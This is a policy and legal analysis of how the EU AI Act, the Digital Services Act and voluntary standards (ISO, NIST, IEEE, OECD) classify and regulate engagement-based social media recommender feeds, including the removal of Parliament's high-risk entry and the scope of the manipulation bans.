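| Requirement | Possible application to a feed |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Describe the "main optimisation goal or goals" and the relevance of the different parameters |
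| Performance measures | Explain why the measures suit this particular system |
| Data governance | Check the data that trains the feed for gaps and bias |
| Record-keeping | Keep logs that let inspectors trace how the system worked |
| Human oversight | Give staff the means to monitor the feed and intervene |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | Test the predictions and protect the feed against manipulation |

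The first two rows matter most for a misspecified objective. The Commission's 2021 draft already required providers of high-risk systems to document what a system "is designed to optimise for". Parliament added requirements to describe the main goal plainly and justify the performance measures. A company whose formula counted a comment 15 times as much as a like might have had to document that weighting and justify how it measured success.

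These duties would not have prohibited any optimization objective. A platform could have truthfully documented that its feed maximized predicted watch time and kept using that objective, unless the authorities found that it had failed to address the resulting risks. The documents were meant for regulators rather than the public. In most cases, the draft also let providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance, which BEUC had criticised as a conflict of interest.

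According to Parliament's summary of its position, users would also have gained the right to complain to a national authority about an AI system, and the right to an explanation of decisions that were based on high-risk systems and significantly affected them. Ranking one video above another probably would not have counted as such a decision.

Platforms might also have avoided the high-risk classification, because under Parliament's text a system on the list was high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights. An earlier draft, published in *AI Act Changes following EP political compromise 2 May 2023* (2023) by the marketing trade body FEDMA, shows how this would have worked. A company that considered its system safe enough would notify the authorities and give its reasons. The authorities would have three months to object, and a company that had wrongly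 classified its system and released it before that deadline could be fined.

Deloitte (2023), the consultancy, therefore told platforms that everything depended on the risk assessment. The test did not fit the reasons for the entry very well, because Parliament had justified listing feeds mainly by their influence on public opinion and elections, while the test covered risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. To keep a feed on the list, an authority would have had to show, for instance, that the feed's influence on an election put people's political rights at significant risk, which is difficult to prove for any one platform.

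### The objections

Industry groups lobbied against the entry in writing. CCIA Europe, an association of computer, communications and internet companies, published *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023) in July, a month after Parliament's vote. The paper urged the negotiators to delete the entry. In October, DOT Europe (2023), which represents large internet companies, sent the negotiators an open letter.

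Both groups' main argument was the overlap with the Digital Services Act. CCIA Europe pointed out that very large platforms already had to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including their recommenders. It opposed adding duties before anyone had seen how this law worked in practice. It also warned of conflicts between enforcers, because the Commission alone supervised the existing duties.

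Parliament had anticipated part of this objection. In its recital, it described the AI Act's duties as a complement that should help platforms comply with the Digital Services Act, and it gave enforcement to the authorities responsible for that law. This reduced the risk of rival regulators, though Deloitte was unsure whether it would prevent overlapping duties. There was some overlap, since the Digital Services Act already let the Commission require platforms to explain how they design and test their algorithms, as MediaLaws' *Recalibrating Platforms’ AI Systems* explains. Parliament's entry would have required platforms to prepare such explanations routinely, not only when the Commission asked.

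The argument about timing was reasonable, but it did not show that the newer law, the Digital Services Act, was sufficient. The first platforms had to complete their risk assessments under the Act by late August 2023. When DOT Europe wrote only two months later that the Act "adequately regulates" the recommenders of very large platforms, it could only be making a prediction.

CCIA Europe also disputed the risk itself. It described recommenders for users' posts as a way to give people a personalised experience, and denied that they posed a significant risk "per se". Its paper gives no evidence for this. CCIA Europe also noted that the Digital Services Act obliges platforms to look for systemic risks from the same systems. That duty does not prove that the risk exists, but it makes it harder to treat the risk as negligible from the start.

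Another objection, from CCIA Europe, was that a provider's size does not indicate the risk of its system, which "is either high-risk, or it is not". This would be a good argument against a threshold based on revenue or staff, but the threshold for very large platforms counts users, and the number of people exposed to a system affects how much harm it can do. CCIA Europe itself supported Parliament's definition of significant risk, which included a system's ability to affect "a plurality of persons". *Regulating high-reach AI* (Söderlund, Engström and colleagues, 2024) later proposed the term "high-reach AI" for systems whose widespread use may create significant risks, with the recommenders of dominant social media platforms as a prominent example.

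CCIA Europe warned that the extra duties could slow the release of recommenders, which platforms also use to show children suitable content and to stop malicious activity. It did not quantify the burden. The concern is plausible because platforms adjust their ranking constantly, and repeated checks could delay improvements as well as harmful changes.

By October, the negotiators were discussing a rule that would automatically treat systems on the list as high-risk if they profiled people. DOT Europe wanted the rule to cover only profiling with significant legal effects on a person. Engagement-based feeds rely on profiling, so if the entry for feeds and the broad version of the rule had both survived, the largest platforms could no longer have argued that their feeds posed no significant risk.

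### Removal in the negotiations

The national governments had agreed on the Council's position in December 2022, six months before Parliament's vote. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), which compares the institutions' texts, shows that the Council's text had no entry for feeds. The Council also wanted to exempt listed systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and unlikely to cause a significant risk. To keep its entry for feeds, Parliament had to persuade the governments to accept it.

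The final law has no entry for the recommenders of very large platforms, and Bertuzzi reports that the proposal to list them was rejected. The negotiators published no explanation. No public document states who asked for the removal, at which meeting the two sides agreed to it, or whether Parliament received anything in return. There is also no proof that the letters from industry changed anyone's mind.

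The overlap with the Digital Services Act is the most likely reason, since the Commission had used the same argument in 2021 and the industry groups repeated it. But overlap alone cannot explain the result, because Parliament had also added AI systems intended to influence elections or voting, and that entry survived. CCIA Europe had asked for its deletion too, citing the Digital Services Act and a planned law on political advertising. Negotiators may have found the election entry easier to defend because it covers systems intended to influence votes, whereas a feed can affect an election without anyone intending it to.

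Parliament may also have given up the entry to protect provisions it cared about more, such as those on foundation models and police use of facial recognition. All of these explanations are inferences. The removal shows that Parliament and the Council could not agree to call the largest feeds high-risk, not that they found the risk to be low.

### The "free-pass" and what followed

On 9 December 2023 the European Commission said in a statement that recommenders would get a "free-pass" because they posed little or no risk to "citizens' rights or safety". The Commission made no exception for very large platforms. It did not mention the largest feeds' legal duties under the Digital Services Act, or Parliament's vote six months earlier to list those feeds as high-risk.

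BEUC called the result "underwhelming" the same day. In BEUC's *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023), its deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, said that consumers rightly worried about manipulation and that the law did too little about it. Her examples of poorly regulated products were virtual assistants, toys with AI and chatbots, but not feeds, which BEUC had criticised in 2021. BEUC did not explain the change, but the Digital Services Act had come into force in the meantime and public debate had moved on to ChatGPT.

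Parliament and the Council formally approved the AI Act in spring 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. The European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) gave spam filters and AI-enabled video games as examples of minimal risk, but not recommenders. In a separate press release that day, the Commission again named recommenders, along with spam filters, as minimal-risk systems.

The AI Act has no list of minimal-risk systems and never describes recommenders as an example of one. The label comes from explanatory material, in which officials use "minimal risk" as a convenient name for the default tier. In a 2026 document on classification, the Council of the EU likewise describes a fourth category of "minimal to no risk", and explains that Annex III lists uses that Parliament and the Council assessed as high-risk.

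## What the AI Act as passed means for an engagement feed

A hypothetical short-video app has 60 million monthly users in the EU, many of them teenagers. Its feed predicts how long a user will watch each video and puts the videos with the longest predicted times first. The company wants people to stay longer, but nobody there wants to harm them.

The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), defines an AI system broadly enough to include this feed. The company's obligations depend mainly on whether the feed meets the conditions of a ban in Article 5 or matches a high-risk use in Annex III.

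### The ban on manipulation

Parliament's amendments broadened the draft ban, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. Under *Article 5*, point 1(a), a regulator now has to establish four things:

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. **Distortion.** Its objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
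3. **Impaired decision.** It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
4. **Harm.** The result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The feed is not subliminal, because users can see every video. It might be deceptive if the company told users that the feed followed their stated wishes when it ranked videos by watch time.

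"Purposefully manipulative" is harder to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate, although the phrase suggests that one is required. Recital 29, which explains the ban, also includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. A user who knows what the app is doing and still can't stop using it might fit this description.

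The Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025. *From Categorical to Contextual* (Nannini, 2025) quotes an analysis of them by the researcher Kris Shrishak, who found that "opaque recommender systems could be within the scope of the prohibitions". By contrast, the guidelines treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if they rest on transparent algorithms and on users' preferences and controls. This distinction helps a company that explains its feed, but does not address whether the feed's objective is good. A feed could keep teenagers awake even if the platform disclosed that it maximizes watch time and offered several settings.

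Distortion is easier to establish than it would have been under the 2021 draft, because an effect is now enough, even without intent. The company's own experiments might show such an effect. If a random half of its users get a chronological feed and watch for 50 minutes a day, while those with the ranked feed watch for 75, the ranking has caused 25 extra minutes of viewing a day.

However, the experiment cannot show that anyone's decisions were impaired. The same 25 minutes would appear if the ranked videos were simply better. To tell the difference, a regulator would need further evidence, for example that many users had tried to stop earlier and failed. It is also unclear what counts as a decision when the next video starts by itself. Lazaro Cabrera (2024), in *A Series on the EU AI Act*, adds that anyone challenging a system must separate its effect from everything else that influences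 a person. She expects the ban's strict requirements to limit its effect.

The Act does not define "significant harm", but *Recital 29* refers to serious effects on physical or psychological health or financial interests, and includes harm that accumulates over time. Months of lost sleep could qualify, but an evening the user regrets probably would not. The company does not have to intend the harm. It could still argue that something outside its control caused the harm, such as a dangerous craze that users started, but this argument would weaken if its own data showed that the feed promoted the craze.

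The feed could therefore meet the conditions on distortion and harm, and arguably the condition on technique. The condition on impaired decisions is the hardest to prove.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must again have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The provision does not require a manipulative technique or an impaired decision.

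This ban fits the invented app better, because many of its users are teenagers. One example in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is a game that uses each child's behaviour to personalise unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. A short-video feed works in a similar way if each unusually good video counts as a reward. But the Commission's game is designed to be addictive, whereas the company behind the invented app only wants people to watch more.

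Much therefore depends on the meaning of "exploits". Even if the feed never receives a user's age, it could learn that a certain pattern of late-night viewing predicts long sessions, and that pattern might be most common among 14-year-olds. A regulator could say that using this pattern exploits their age, while the company would reply that it applies the same formula to everyone.

In a consultation before the guidelines appeared, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) asked the Commission to treat recommenders that exploit vulnerabilities as prohibited. ICCL's *Submission on the Prohibitions under the EU AI Act* (2024) quotes TikTok executives as saying "the younger the user the better the performance". If accurate, the quote is relevant because it links the system's success to age, but it does not by itself establish significant harm. ICCL also cites an internal Facebook finding that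 64% of people who joined extremist groups did so because of the company's recommendations. This finding is evidence about behaviour but does not identify a vulnerability that the ban covers.

The list of vulnerabilities leaves out many people a feed might harm. A lonely adult is not covered unless the loneliness is connected with age, disability, or social or economic situation. An adult with an eating disorder might be covered if the condition counts as a disability, which would depend on its severity and duration.

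Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that they require a case-by-case assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that complying with the Digital Services Act can help a company show that it respects the bans. But a platform could break the Digital Services Act's rule against manipulative interfaces without breaking the AI Act's bans because, as Lazaro Cabrera points out, that rule requires no proof of a changed decision or significant harm.

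### Why the high-risk list leaves out an ordinary feed

In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation. Under this draft interpretation, the list of high-risk uses in Annex III is exhaustive, and it covers a system only if the provider's intended purpose includes one of those uses. The invented feed is meant to suggest videos that people will watch. No entry covers this, so the feed is not high-risk.

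The guidelines are not binding, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

The nearest entry, point 8(b), covers AI whose intended purpose is to sway the result of an election or referendum, or the way people vote. In 2024 Lazaro Cabrera called it an unanswered question whether this included recommenders that suggest content relevant to elections. The Commission's draft now gives examples that help to answer it:

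| System | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| A specialised recommender that targets political adverts | Yes |
| A chatbot that a party uses to win over voters | Yes |
| An AI tool that matches voters with parties | Yes |
| A neutral chatbot that gives polling times | No |
| Software that schedules rallies | No |

The examples do not include an ordinary video feed, but the reasoning suggests that one would fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission says that the intended purpose is decisive and the system's actual result is "immaterial". A party's chatbot is therefore high-risk even if it persuades nobody, while a feed that shifts thousands of votes as a by-product of maximizing watch time is not. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) describes the high-risk rules as particularly relevant to democracy because they affect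 election integrity. The rules' reliance on intention considerably limits that effect for feeds.

If a platform also sells political adverts, the software that targets them could be high-risk even if the main feed is not. Under the draft, AI components that together serve a listed purpose count as one system, though genuinely separable components can stay outside it. The company would therefore have a reason to keep its advert-targeting software separate from the feed.

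Lazaro Cabrera also argued that a high-risk label would add little to what the Digital Services Act already requires. This is largely true of transparency towards users. The argument is less convincing for the misspecified objective, because under a high-risk label the invented company would have to document "watch time" as its objective in a file that regulators could inspect.

### Could creators bring feeds back onto the list?

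In November 2024 Bertuzzi suggested that recommenders might re-enter the Act's scope through a "backdoor". The fourth area of Annex III is "employment, workers' management and access to self-employment", and many people earn their living by posting videos. A change in ranking can greatly reduce their income.

The feed itself probably doesn't qualify, because "access to self-employment" appears only in the name of the area. The two uses listed under it are narrower:

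- **Point 4(a)** covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including by targeting job adverts.
- **Point 4(b)** covers systems intended for certain decisions within work-related relationships, such as setting terms, ending contracts, allocating tasks on the basis of personal traits, or evaluating performance.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* likewise names recruitment, selection and the management of work-related relationships as the main concerns for employers. The video company could say that its feed chooses videos for viewers and does not recruit or manage anyone.

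Software that decides which creators to admit to a revenue-sharing programme or expel from it is a stronger candidate. The programme involves a contract, and the Act's recital on employment mentions people who provide services through platforms. Lawmakers probably had couriers and drivers in mind, so a court would have to decide whether a creator's contract is also "work-related".

Even if creators won that argument, the requirements would apply to the software that manages them. They might protect creators from being expelled unfairly, but they would not require the company to examine how its feed affects viewers.

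### Profiling and Nannini's paradox

The feed profiles its users, since it analyses personal data to predict their interests. This alone does not make it high-risk. Under Article 6, profiling matters only at the end of a sequence:

1. The provider checks whether the system's intended purpose matches a use in Annex III. If it doesn't, the system is not high-risk under the list.
2. If it does, the provider can claim an exemption when the system meets one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for a human assessment.
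3. If the system profiles people, the provider cannot use the exemption.

The invented feed never gets past the first step.

Nannini argues that the rule on profiling creates a "profiling paradox". The rule treats helpful personalisation the same as harmful manipulation because both involve profiling, and it may encourage companies to replace transparent personalised systems with opaque ones that do not profile. He notes that the legal definition of profiling is broad enough to cover music services as well as credit-scoring systems.

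The comparison is correct as a matter of definition, but the consequences differ:

| System | Listed use? | Effect of profiling |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Yes | No exemption |
| Job board that selects candidates | Yes | No exemption |
| University course recommender | Only if it does something listed, such as evaluating learning outcomes | No exemption if listed |
| Music recommender | No | None |
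| Short-video feed | No | None |

Nannini ties the paradox to the areas in Annex III, and within them he has a point. A job board that helps people find unfamiliar careers faces the same requirements as one that repeats past discrimination. But he sometimes writes as if any system in a sensitive area were high-risk, whereas the European Commission stresses that only particular uses within each area are.

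His claim about incentives is weaker. A company that stops profiling would still need to meet one of the four conditions, and a recommender will often meet none of them. Under the draft guidelines, software that scores or ranks information is unlikely to perform a "narrow procedural task", and software that produces a specific recommendation does more than prepare for a decision. A job board could therefore stop profiling and still be high-risk.

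As a remedy, Nannini proposes that courts judge "significant risk" by four factors: how much a recommendation weighs in the final decision, how easily the person can reverse the outcome, how transparent the system is, and how much control users have. He applies them to news feeds on major platforms and observes that single choices are easy to reverse but cumulative effects on a person's worldview may persist. The factors are useful for thinking about feeds, but applying them as law faces two obstacles. News feeds are not a listed use, so a court would not get as far as deciding whether their risk is significant, and the Commission's draft rules out any separate assessment of risk beyond the four conditions in the Act.

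For feeds, the difficulty is almost the opposite of the one Nannini describes. The video app profiles 60 million people but is subject to none of the high-risk requirements, all of which apply to a small job board that profiles its users.

### Existing platform duties and the 2026 changes

Recital 118 of the AI Act addresses AI systems built into very large platforms. These systems are subject to the risk-management rules of the Digital Services Act, so regulators should presume that a platform has met the "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

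The presumption has little effect on the video app, because an ordinary feed has no high-risk obligations. It could have mattered a great deal if the final Act had kept Parliament's entry for social media feeds. According to the recital, the design of a platform's algorithms can contribute to systemic risks.

The legal publisher Mondaq reports a political agreement on 7 May 2026 to amend the AI Act. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect in late July. It postpones the requirements for uses listed in Annex III by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay does not affect an ordinary feed, but it does apply to a recommender that targets political adverts. If such a recommender is already on the market by the new date, the requirements will generally apply only once its design changes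 significantly.

The amendment matters more for enforcing the bans, because it gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built into very large platforms. The office can order a company to provide access to its systems and explain them, and it can inspect premises. These powers partly remove an obstacle Lazaro Cabrera raised in 2024, when she warned that the evidence needed to prove manipulation might emerge only through extensive testing. Fines for breaking a ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

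Officials will still normally begin with the Digital Services Act. The amendment makes a platform's risk assessments, safeguards and audits under that law the "first point of entry" for assessing its AI, although the AI Office can investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so documents from a case about addictive design might be unavailable for a case about manipulation.

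The amendment's recitals justify central supervision on the grounds of the platforms' reach and their "potential to cause complex and large societal harms". This differs sharply from the "free-pass" of December 2023, although the feed is still not on the high-risk list.

### The problem of gradual preference change

Neither ban mentions people's preferences. Suppose the video app shows a man a few clips about sports betting because he likes football. He watches them, the app shows him more, and a year later gambling is an important part of his life. At each step he chose a video he wanted to see. A regulator looking for an impaired decision might not find one, even if the sequence changed his preferences.

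Matija Franklin and co-authors described this problem in *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a critique of the draft Act. They argue that preferences guide behaviour, but past behaviour also forms new preferences, so it may be hard to tell whether a recommender is learning a taste or creating one. The effects can also spread to other parts of a person's life.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, concentrated on harm, which they pointed out can build up without any single event being serious. One example they gave was engagement and "dwell" metrics, which measure how long people stay. They thought the draft bans might have "little practical impact". They found one of the Commission's illustrations, an inaudible sound that makes lorry drivers work longer than is safe, close to fantasy.

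Lawmakers met some of these criticisms, but not the central one:

| Criticism of the draft | Final Act |
|---|---|
| It covered only subliminal techniques | Adds manipulative and deceptive techniques |
| It required an intention to distort behaviour | An effect is enough |
| It overlooked harm that builds up | Recital 29 includes accumulated harm |
| It ignored psychological traits that make people easier to influence | Adds social and economic situation, but not such traits |
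| It did not count lost time or autonomy as harm | Still requires "significant harm", without naming either |
| It did not address gradual changes in preferences | Still does not mention them |

The main argument against going further is that a broader ban would cover ordinary persuasion. Teachers, novelists and friends all change what people want, as does a cooking video that starts a lifelong hobby. *Recital 29* accordingly protects common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising. Parliament's negotiators had kept the word "purposeful" in their version of the ban for the same reason. Franklin and co-authors accept that an algorithm which never changed anyone's behaviour would be ineffective, and they call for a new "science of preferences" to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation. Until researchers can reliably make that distinction, a company could not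 know in advance whether its feed was legal under a broader ban.

This is a good argument against banning preference change as such, but a much weaker one against requiring large platforms to measure their feeds' effects and reduce the harmful ones. Regulators could impose that requirement without drawing a sharp line between persuasion and manipulation.

A narrower ban is also possible. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested replacing a strict test of harm with a "reasonable person" standard like the one in Canadian privacy law. In 2026 lawmakers took another approach when they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. That ban can cover systems not intended for this purpose if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

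A similar rule could cover a feed that foreseeably damages teenagers' sleep, without requiring proof that the feed impaired anyone's decisions. It would be harder to apply to a feed that shapes users' preferences, because an inspector could not detect that from a single output, as they could a forbidden image.

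## What technical standards and voluntary frameworks say

While the AI Act developed from an expert group's ideas into law, standards bodies and international organisations were writing their own guidance on AI risk. They did not agree on how risky recommenders are. Some used recommenders as an example of harmless AI, sometimes while warning about echo chambers in the same document. Others wrote general rules without judging particular applications. Almost all of this guidance is voluntary, and none of it requires a company to show that its feed has the right objective.

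### Songs, shopping and addiction in the EU experts' texts

Experts appointed by the European Commission in 2018 finished their guidelines in April 2019. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists their seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and societal well-being.

In the full text, the experts used recommenders as examples of AI that raises milder ethical concerns. They wrote that software that recommends songs does not raise the same concerns as software that proposes critical medical treatments. In a footnote on how much explanation people should get about a system, they wrote that inaccurate shopping recommendations cause little ethical concern compared with software that assesses prisoners for parole.

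Both comparisons are reasonable, since a bad song wastes only a few minutes of the listener's time. But the second is based on what happens when the output is inaccurate, and an engagement-based feed can also do harm when its predictions are correct. Neither example involves a social media feed, so they can't support a judgement that such feeds are safe.

The same experts warned that AI can influence behaviour in ways people find hard to detect, including manipulation and conditioning. They did not connect this warning to song or shopping recommendations.

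The experts' checklist addressed recommender systems more directly. More than 350 organisations and individuals took part in its pilot, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). In the final version, the experts listed recommender systems and predictive policing as examples of software that guides or influences human decisions. They asked developers whether their system risks encouraging addictive behaviour or manipulating users, and what they have done about it. They also asked about harm to society or democracy.

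A company answering honestly would have had to say yes to several of these questions about a large engagement-based feed. Nine months before it proposed the AI Act, the Commission had a checklist from its own advisers that covered addiction. But companies fill in the checklist themselves and need not show anyone the answers. It also has no question about whether the system's objective is the right one, so a company could add a bedtime reminder, record it as its measure against addiction, and continue to maximize watch time.

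*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, by Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, describes a trial of the checklist in which three researchers and the company concerned each assessed the same product recommender independently. The recommender was part of an industrial service, so the trial is weak evidence about social media.

### The OECD's scattered warnings

The OECD (2022) published a framework to help policymakers describe and compare AI systems. It covers recommenders, engagement and badly chosen goals, but mostly in separate places.

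| Subject of the passage | Examples given | The OECD's point |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Restaurant recommendations | A low-risk context that may not need costly checks, although it affects some aspects of self-determination |
| Personalisation | Netflix, Amazon | Can conflict with self-determination and contribute to disinformation and echo chambers |
| Business models | Services funded by advertising | The business model can determine the objective, such as "maximising engagement" |
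| AI models | None | Some leading experts want objectives specified very carefully to fulfil human goals |
| Goal-driven optimisation | Games, logistics, advertising auctions | With an imperfectly defined goal, a system may drift from its intended behaviour |

The fourth row cites a 2019 work by Stuart Russell. Together, these passages nearly describe an engagement-based feed with a misspecified objective, but the OECD never connected them. It classed recommenders under personalisation and discussed badly defined goals under a different task. Although a system can have several tasks, an official who classified a feed only as personalisation would find the warning about echo chambers but miss the one about goals.

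The phrase "drift away from intended behaviour" also describes a malfunction better than a feed that works as planned. In a less prominent but more relevant passage, the OECD explains that reusing data collected for another purpose can create a gap between a task's ideal objective and the version the data can express. Watch time has this weakness as a proxy for what users value.

The OECD also tested its framework by surveying people who used it to classify real systems. Of the 151 people who completed the survey, 51 classified a shopping recommender, more than chose any other system. Their agreement on its risks to human rights and its effects on well-being was only "medium", which for these questions meant that between 50% and 65% typically gave the same answer.

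The framework lists three typical criteria for assigning risk levels: how serious and probable the harm is, how many people the system affects, and how much choice they have. It does not assign levels itself. The Commission had included similar criteria among the ten it set out in 2021.

These ideas were familiar to people close to the AI Act. The OECD's working group included four officials from the Commission department responsible for the Act and two from the US standards agency. The OECD published the framework too late to influence the Commission's draft, but 16 months before Parliament voted to list social media feeds as high-risk.

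### Whose objectives count in the ISO standards

ISO 31000, a risk management standard for all kinds of organisations, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad. A risk assessment depends largely on whose objectives the assessor considers.

Suppose a video platform wants to raise average viewing from 50 to 55 minutes a day and is choosing between two ranking formulas. Tests suggest that formula A would produce 54 to 56 minutes and formula B 45 to 65. If viewing time is the only objective, A carries less risk because its result is more certain. If A reaches the target by keeping teenagers awake, their lost sleep does not count as a risk unless it leads to something the company cares about, such as a fine or an advertiser boycott.

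On this reading, an engagement-based feed becomes less risky as it gets better at holding people's attention. But the definition does not require this reading, because ISO 31000 allows objectives of different kinds and at different levels. A company could add the objective "do not harm users' sleep" and would then have to treat formula A as a serious risk.

The standards that ISO and its partner body IEC have written for AI also rule out looking only at the company's own interests:

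| Standard | Status | Effects on people |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), on AI risk management | Guidance | Organisations should assess the consequences for the business, for individuals and for society separately |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on AI management systems | Requirements for organisations that choose to adopt it | They must assess and document possible consequences for individuals, groups and societies |
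| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), on AI impact assessments | Guidance | Organisations should consider foreseeable benefits and harms, as well as failures and misuse |

A platform that followed these standards would have to look beyond watch time and consider how its feed affects users and society, even if everything worked as planned. The narrow reading of ISO 31000 explains how a company might overlook these effects, but it is a poor description of what the AI standards require.

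The weakness is that the company then largely decides for itself which risks to accept. It could find that its feed makes many teenagers lose 20 minutes of sleep a night, record this, judge it acceptable and carry on. An outside auditor can certify that the company meets ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI, not whether a particular feed is good for people.

None of the three standards sorts applications into risk tiers, so none of them rates recommenders as low or high risk. A company could apply them equally to a music app, a social network or a medical device.

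The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines risk in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. The framework counts harm to individuals, communities and society, including harm to democratic participation. It does not single out recommenders.

NIST recommends that organisations document a system's purpose, business value and likely effects on people. It also recommends that they later determine whether the system achieves its stated objectives and whether to proceed with it. An engagement-based feed could easily meet its objectives, because it does raise engagement. When deciding whether to proceed, managers could ask whether raising engagement was a good idea, though NIST does not tell them to. NIST also cautions that measures of risk can be too simple or open to gaming, which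 is close to Goodhart's law.

### Measuring well-being instead

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, went further than the other bodies by publishing IEEE 7010 in 2020, a recommended practice for assessing how AI affects human well-being. Developers identify the people a system might affect and consult them. They then choose indicators from 12 areas, such as health, community and satisfaction with life, and collect data on them. They use the results to improve the system, then repeat the process.

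Applying IEEE 7010 to a feed could mean regularly asking users about their sleep, mood and friendships, and comparing the answers with changes in the ranking. The company would then have a measure of success that does not depend on engagement. IEEE 7010 comes closest of these documents to testing whether engagement is the right objective, since it could show that well-being was falling while watch time rose.

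Small effects would make this difficult, but not impossible. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, the upper end of what Cunningham and colleagues reported for typical ranking changes, a company would need survey answers from roughly 6,300 people in each of two groups, assuming the conventional 5% significance level and 80% chance of finding a real effect. A platform with 45 million users could survey that many people, but a start-up might not be able to.

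In 2017 the IEEE also began P7008, a project on ethical "nudging" by robots and other intelligent systems. Its description covers both open and hidden suggestions, but only those designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions, so it would leave out a feed's unintended effects.

IEEE 7010 gave engineers a method they could use, but there seems to be no public evidence that a large social media company has applied it to its main feed.

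### How the risk tiers direct standards work

The AI Act describes its requirements for high-risk systems in broad terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards fill in the details. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission has accepted for this purpose, regulators presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

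The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Its request follows the high-risk requirements and covers subjects such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Those requirements don't apply to an ordinary feed, so the request gave nobody a reason to develop a test for the feed's objective.

An early judgement that a system is low risk can be hard to correct. The Commission had left social well-being out of its proposal as too vague, but standards are one of the main ways to make a vague aim checkable by an inspector. By keeping feeds off the high-risk list, lawmakers also removed a strong incentive to write those standards, and the lack of an agreed test remains an argument against regulating feeds' effects on well-being.

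A feed's operator can voluntarily adopt any of the new standards. The Digital Services Act also requires the Commission to support voluntary standards on recommenders, but these cover how platforms present choices to users and explain the main factors in the ranking, not which objective a platform should pursue.

Work on the standards for high-risk systems has been slow and missed its original deadline of April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including assigning a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). At a meeting in Copenhagen a month later, the Commission again pressed for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European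 standards supporting the AI Act*.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, officials must check it against the Act before its reference can appear in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard legal effect. A standard published in December 2026 may therefore not help companies prove compliance until well into 2027.

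## Explanations for the low-risk label, tested against other countries

EU institutions made three separate choices about recommenders: the Commission omitted feeds in 2021, negotiators removed Parliament's entry in 2023, and the "free-pass" press release went out that December. Someone who thought feeds were dangerous could have accepted both omissions if they believed another law covered feeds, but could not honestly have written the press release. An explanation may therefore fit one choice but not another.

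At least seven explanations are plausible, and several could be true together. China, Canada, Brazil, Colorado and South Korea drafted rules on AI or algorithms in the same period, so their choices offer a rough test of these explanations.

### A separate law and a broad word

The best-documented explanation is that the EU left feeds to the Digital Services Act. The Commission relied on that law in its impact assessment, and industry groups repeated the argument in 2023. Kaminski and Selbst's *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* describes this reliance on other laws as a general feature of the AI Act, which leaves much of the work of protecting individuals to data protection, consumer and platform law. The paper also notes that EU platform regulation developed slowly between 2000 and 2022, whereas the AI Act took three years and had no predecessor. Officials who wanted to regulate feeds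 therefore had good reason to use platform law, where the EU had more experience.

The Digital Services Act also suits feeds better than the AI Act does, because its heaviest duties depend on how many people a service reaches, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out. Most of the AI Act's high-risk list depends instead on what a system is for.

*Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023), a study of how people perceive recommenders, called the Digital Services Act's mandates for them "weak and limited in their scope". That judgment came before any platform had completed a risk assessment. Even if the law later proved weak, lawmakers could have sincerely relied on it.

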